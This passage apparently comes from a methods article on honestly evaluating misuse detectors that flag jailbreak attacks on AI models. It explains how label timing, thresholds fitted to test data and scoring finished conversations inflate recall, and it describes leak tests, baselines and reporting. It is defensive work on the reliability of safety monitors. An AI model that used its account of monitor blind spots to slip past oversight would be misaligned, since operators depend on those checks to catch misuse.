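| Each finished conversation gets its highest score | 60% | 30% |
| Threshold chosen on these 15 conversations | 40% | 0% |
| All three leaks | 80% | 0% |

With immediate labels, template P goes on the list after the attack on day 1, so the detector appears to catch the attack on day 4. Scoring finished conversations gives credit for the late flag on day 6. An evaluator who has already seen all the scores can raise the threshold to 0.85, which removes the false alarms without losing a correct flag.

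These numbers only illustrate how the leaks work, since with five attacks the 95% confidence interval for the honest recall runs from about 5% to 85%. An invented stream like this is still useful for checking an evaluation program, because the correct answers are known in advance, and a program whose results differ from 40% and 30% has a fault.

Synthetic data streams are a poor basis for choosing a detector. Awad and Sengar compared 15 classifiers on six synthetic and six real streams. The methods with the best balance of performance and resource use on the synthetic streams were not the best choices on the real ones.

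### A benchmark that released labels too early

The immediate-label error affected the Temporal Graph Benchmark, a widely used research benchmark that tests predictions about changing networks, for about three years. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026) audited four of its datasets in *Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard*. One of the benchmark's tasks is to predict which music genres a user will listen to.

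The audit gives each label a query time, when the model must predict it, and an availability time, when all the events it summarises have happened. On three of the datasets, each label describes a single day about five days after its timestamp. The benchmark's program gave the model the label one day after the timestamp, five or six days before anyone could have calculated it.

Wang and colleagues corrected the program with two switches. One withholds every event from the query time onwards, and the other withholds each label until its availability time. They used both switches in training, tuning and testing, because a model trained with early labels learns to rely on them.

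After the correction, methods that used past labels lost 3% to 17% of their score for ranking the top ten answers on these three datasets. Methods that used only the record of interactions were unaffected. The best published model has a version for each kind of input. The label version had looked better on all three datasets, but the interaction version was ahead after the correction.

The fourth dataset covers yearly trade between countries. The program gave the model all of a year's trade before the model predicted how that trade was distributed. A simple counter that learned nothing scored a perfect 1.000, which fell to 0.855 after the correction.

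Nobody in these datasets is trying to evade a detector, so the 3% to 17% isn't an estimate for misuse detection. The corrected scores are still optimistic, because Wang and colleagues release each label at about the earliest moment it could exist, and a real operator would usually get it later.

The same mistake could easily occur in a moderation database that stores a conversation's date but not the date of its verdict. Documentation may not reveal the mistake. The benchmark's documentation described each label as covering the following week, and Wang and colleagues found the true period by comparing the labels with events from different days. An operator could similarly compare the dates in its training data with the reviewers' logs.

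### Changing the future to test the past

A more general test for leakage is to change the future and see whether any past result moves. Let *E* and *E*′ be two versions of the traffic that contain the same information up to decision time *d*. A detector that uses no later information must satisfy

*s*(*d*; *E*) = *s*(*d*; *E*′)

where *s* is its score at *d*. The same must be true of its threshold and its verdict. An evaluator can run the whole pipeline once, delete or scramble everything after *d*, and run it again with the same random seeds. The second run has to repeat the training and the choice of threshold, or the test will miss leaks in those steps.

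This test would expose each leak in the fifteen conversations. If the evaluator changes the verdict that arrives on day 8, the flag on day 4 disappears in the version with immediate labels. If the evaluator replaces the last turn on day 6 with "thanks", the version that scores finished conversations loses credit for catching that attack. If the evaluator raises the scores of the later harmless conversations, the threshold chosen on the test data moves. None of these changes affects an earlier result in the honest version.

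Abolfadl automated the test with property-based testing, in which software invents many small streams and tries to find one that breaks a stated rule. Some of the tests replaced all payments from a chosen time onwards and checked that no earlier value changed. Others checked that the programs for stored and live data produced identical values. Together they found three faults that human reviewers of the code had missed:

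- An account's first payment appeared to have one payment before it.
- The program confused an account's history as a sender with its history as a receiver.
- A payment's history included other payments made in the same millisecond.

Only the last fault is clearly about the order of events. The first two show that such tests can also catch ordinary programming errors. Abolfadl writes that all three would have inflated the results, but does not report by how much.

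*Information-Matched Auditing of Conversational Emotion-Shift Forecasting* (Wen, Zhang and Tan, 2026) applied the test to models that predict whether the emotion in a conversation will change at the next turn. Replacing later inputs with random noise did not change the earlier outputs at all.

They also gave a model later turns on purpose. On MELD, one of their dialogue collections, adding the next turn raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.685, but adding all later turns raised it only to 0.632. More leakage can therefore produce a smaller gain, so an unremarkable score doesn't show that a test is free of leakage.

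### What a clean result can miss

A leak test may find nothing because it doesn't work, so the evaluator should also try it on a planted leak and fix the test if it misses the leak. In *bioLeak*, Korkmaz (2026) planted a leak in simulated medical data by adding a feature calculated from the true outcomes. This raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.92, even though the training and test patients were correctly separated.

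*A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System* (2026) describes a related check for a data-search system that remembers earlier queries. The system runs once with only past queries in memory and once with later ones too. A third, deliberately careless run loads the whole log before the evaluation starts. Its results should match those of the run with later queries. If they don't, the test setup is faulty. The same check would suit a misuse detector that looks up similar past conversations.

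Even a working test can miss leaks. Fonseca (2026), in *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference*, built 33 leaking programs. A test that changed future data and compared the results missed 18 of them. Some leaks occurred at times the test had not sampled, and some changes were too small to alter the final decision. Because the programs were designed to be hard to catch, 18 out of 33 is not a typical miss rate.

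Three changes could help avoid these failures. On a small invented stream, an evaluator can test every decision time instead of a sample. Comparing scores as well as verdicts reveals score changes too small to change a verdict. The evaluator can also alter what comes after each decision in several ways, for example by swapping harmful and harmless labels as well as deleting text.

Fonseca's own method checks the program without running it, by tracing when each piece of data becomes available. It caught all 33 leaks but also rejected 15 of 20 clean programs. It works only if the time when data becomes available doesn't depend on the data's values. Misuse labels may not meet this condition, because reviewers may see a conversation sooner if it has a high score. Fonseca proves that no method can certify every program when availability can depend on values.

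None of these tests can detect leakage through the base model's pretraining, because scrambling the traffic leaves the model's weights unchanged.

A test result that shows no leakage can also go out of date. *The Hidden Look-Ahead* (2026), which examines electricity-market data, reports that a rule for selecting data can start to leak when the clocks change or a supplier alters its processing. An operator should therefore repeat the tests for every new version of the pipeline and record arrival times as new data comes in.

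The evaluator should also test the exact file that the operator will deploy. Abolfadl converted a finished model to another format, which changed its average score by less than one ten-millionth. Alerts still rose by 12%, from 6,458 to 7,232, because the threshold was very low, about 0.0004, and many payments scored close to it.

### A baseline with the same information

A detector can beat a simple baseline only because it has more information. Wen and colleagues compared six learned models with a table that gives the probability of a change for each current emotion. They ran the comparison once with the true current emotion hidden from both the models and the table, and once with it given to both. When it was hidden, the table used a simple classifier's guess. The results below are AUCs.

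| Dialogues | True current emotion | Learned models | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELD | Hidden | 0.600–0.629 | 0.588 |
| MELD | Given | 0.612–0.644 | 0.676 |
| DailyDialog | Hidden | 0.741–0.748 | 0.580 |
| DailyDialog | Given | 0.800–0.826 | 0.694 |

On MELD, the learned models did better than the table when the true emotion was hidden, but worse when it was given. An evaluator who gave the true emotion to only one side could make either one win. On DailyDialog, the learned models were clearly better in both cases, so the result there doesn't depend on this choice.

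The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the learned models could use the true emotion at every earlier turn, while the table used only the most recent one. This makes the table's lead on MELD more impressive.

When a misuse detector's inputs include an account's confirmed violations as well as its messages, a suitable baseline would flag every account with a confirmed violation in the past month, using the same verdicts as the detector, with the same delay. If the detector can't beat this baseline at the same number of alerts, there is little evidence that reading the messages helps.

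### What to report

For the fifteen conversations, a short report could look like this:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Recall in time | 2 of 5 attacks (40%) |
| FPR per turn | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| FPR per conversation | 3 of 10 (30%), against a target of 10% |
| Alerts per day | 0.6 |
| Recall in time, by period | 1 of 3 on days 1–5, 1 of 2 on days 6–10 |
| Label coverage | 5 of 15 conversations by the end of day 10, all by day 17 |

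An honest evaluation would report results by month, the base model's training cut-off, and separate recall for attacks that first appeared after that date. It should also report label coverage, including the share of unflagged conversations that anyone reviewed.

Reporting recall and FPR separately each month helps the operator see what has changed. Prati and de Faria point out that precision and F1 move when the share of harmful items changes, even if the detector is as good as before. That change doesn't affect recall or FPR, provided that the attacks stay the same.

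The number of alerts matters because the detector that is best on average may not be best at the operator's alert limit. In Abolfadl's test, adding simple network features nearly tripled the area under the precision-recall curve, from 0.0053 to 0.0144, but at 200 alerts a day, recall fell from 91% to 80%. The test data contained only 44 confirmed cases, so that drop amounts to five payments.

This comparison also has a small leak, because Abolfadl took the network models' threshold for 200 alerts a day from the finished test scores.

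### Existing checklists and published evaluations

Researchers in other fields already use reporting checklists. TRIPOD+AI has 27 items for studies of clinical prediction models, including one on how the developers chose their thresholds. *REFORMS* (2024) covers machine-learning research in any science. Nineteen researchers agreed on the 32 questions and matching guidelines in its preprint, *reforms* (2023).

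These checklists help readers spot problems, but following them doesn't make a test honest. Developers who chose a threshold on the test data could satisfy the TRIPOD+AI item by saying so. A misuse evaluation also needs details specific to live conversations, such as whether the flag came before the user saw the harmful reply.

The main published evaluations of safeguards each meet part of this standard:

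| Evaluation | Recall in time | Unit for false alarms | Results over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Partly, in an appendix | Share of production traffic refused | No |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Partly, through red-teaming | Query | One month, as a single figure |
| Alfano and colleagues | Partly, by chunk | Session | No |
| Piet and colleagues | Single prompts only | Prompt | Yes |
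| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Conversation | No |

None of the five studies estimates recall on live traffic. Piet and colleagues follow the protocol's time order most closely, but their base model is newer than the attacks in their test. Some of the gaps reflect different aims. For example, Zhang and colleagues were testing a method for setting thresholds, not tracking a detector over a year.

### What the protocol costs

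A time-ordered test leaves fewer attacks to test on. Suppose an operator has 100 dated attacks from each month of a year. Training on the first nine months leaves 300 for the test, which gives a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points for a recall near 90%. If the evaluator retrains the detector every month and tests it on the following month's attacks, the test set grows to 1,100 and the margin falls to about 1.8 points. The result then describes the operator's retraining process over the year, not just the latest detector.

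Leaving a gap between the training and test periods can also waste much of the data. Abolfadl first planned a 30-day gap, which would have removed 79% of the usable data. Shortening the gap to one day was reasonable because the data included the date of each verdict, so the program could exclude late labels individually.

Monthly results will be noisy however the evaluator arranges the data. If a detector catches 9 of 10 attacks in March, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. Recall is undefined for a month without confirmed attacks, since the calculation is zero divided by zero. Some monitoring software fills in 0% or 100%, which produces sudden jumps on a chart. Prati and de Faria recommend leaving the value blank.

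Evaluators can compare two detectors with less noise by running both on the same traffic and measuring the difference in their results. They should estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole days or conversations, as Abolfadl did with days, because neighbouring items are related. A larger leaky test is not a good alternative, because more data would not remove an error like the one that final labels caused in Miller and colleagues' malware test.

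Operators also can't publish private conversations, but they can publish the written plan, the totals, and the code for the leak tests with an invented stream. Fonseca did something similar with confidential market data, releasing artificial data that lets others check the method but not the exact figures.

An outside auditor could check whether past verdicts had been changed. Abolfadl's system stores its decisions in a chain in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. But an operator could change a verdict and then rebuild the chain, so the auditor needs to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint as the test proceeds. Even an unbroken chain doesn't prove that the original entries were correct.

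Finally, the protocol includes the real retraining schedule so that the test doesn't underrate a detector that the operator would have updated. Emergency updates also need a rule set in advance, such as adding a template to the blocklist within 24 hours of a confirmed attack. If the evaluator decides afterwards which attacks would have prompted an update, the detector will get its fixes just before the attacks that needed them.
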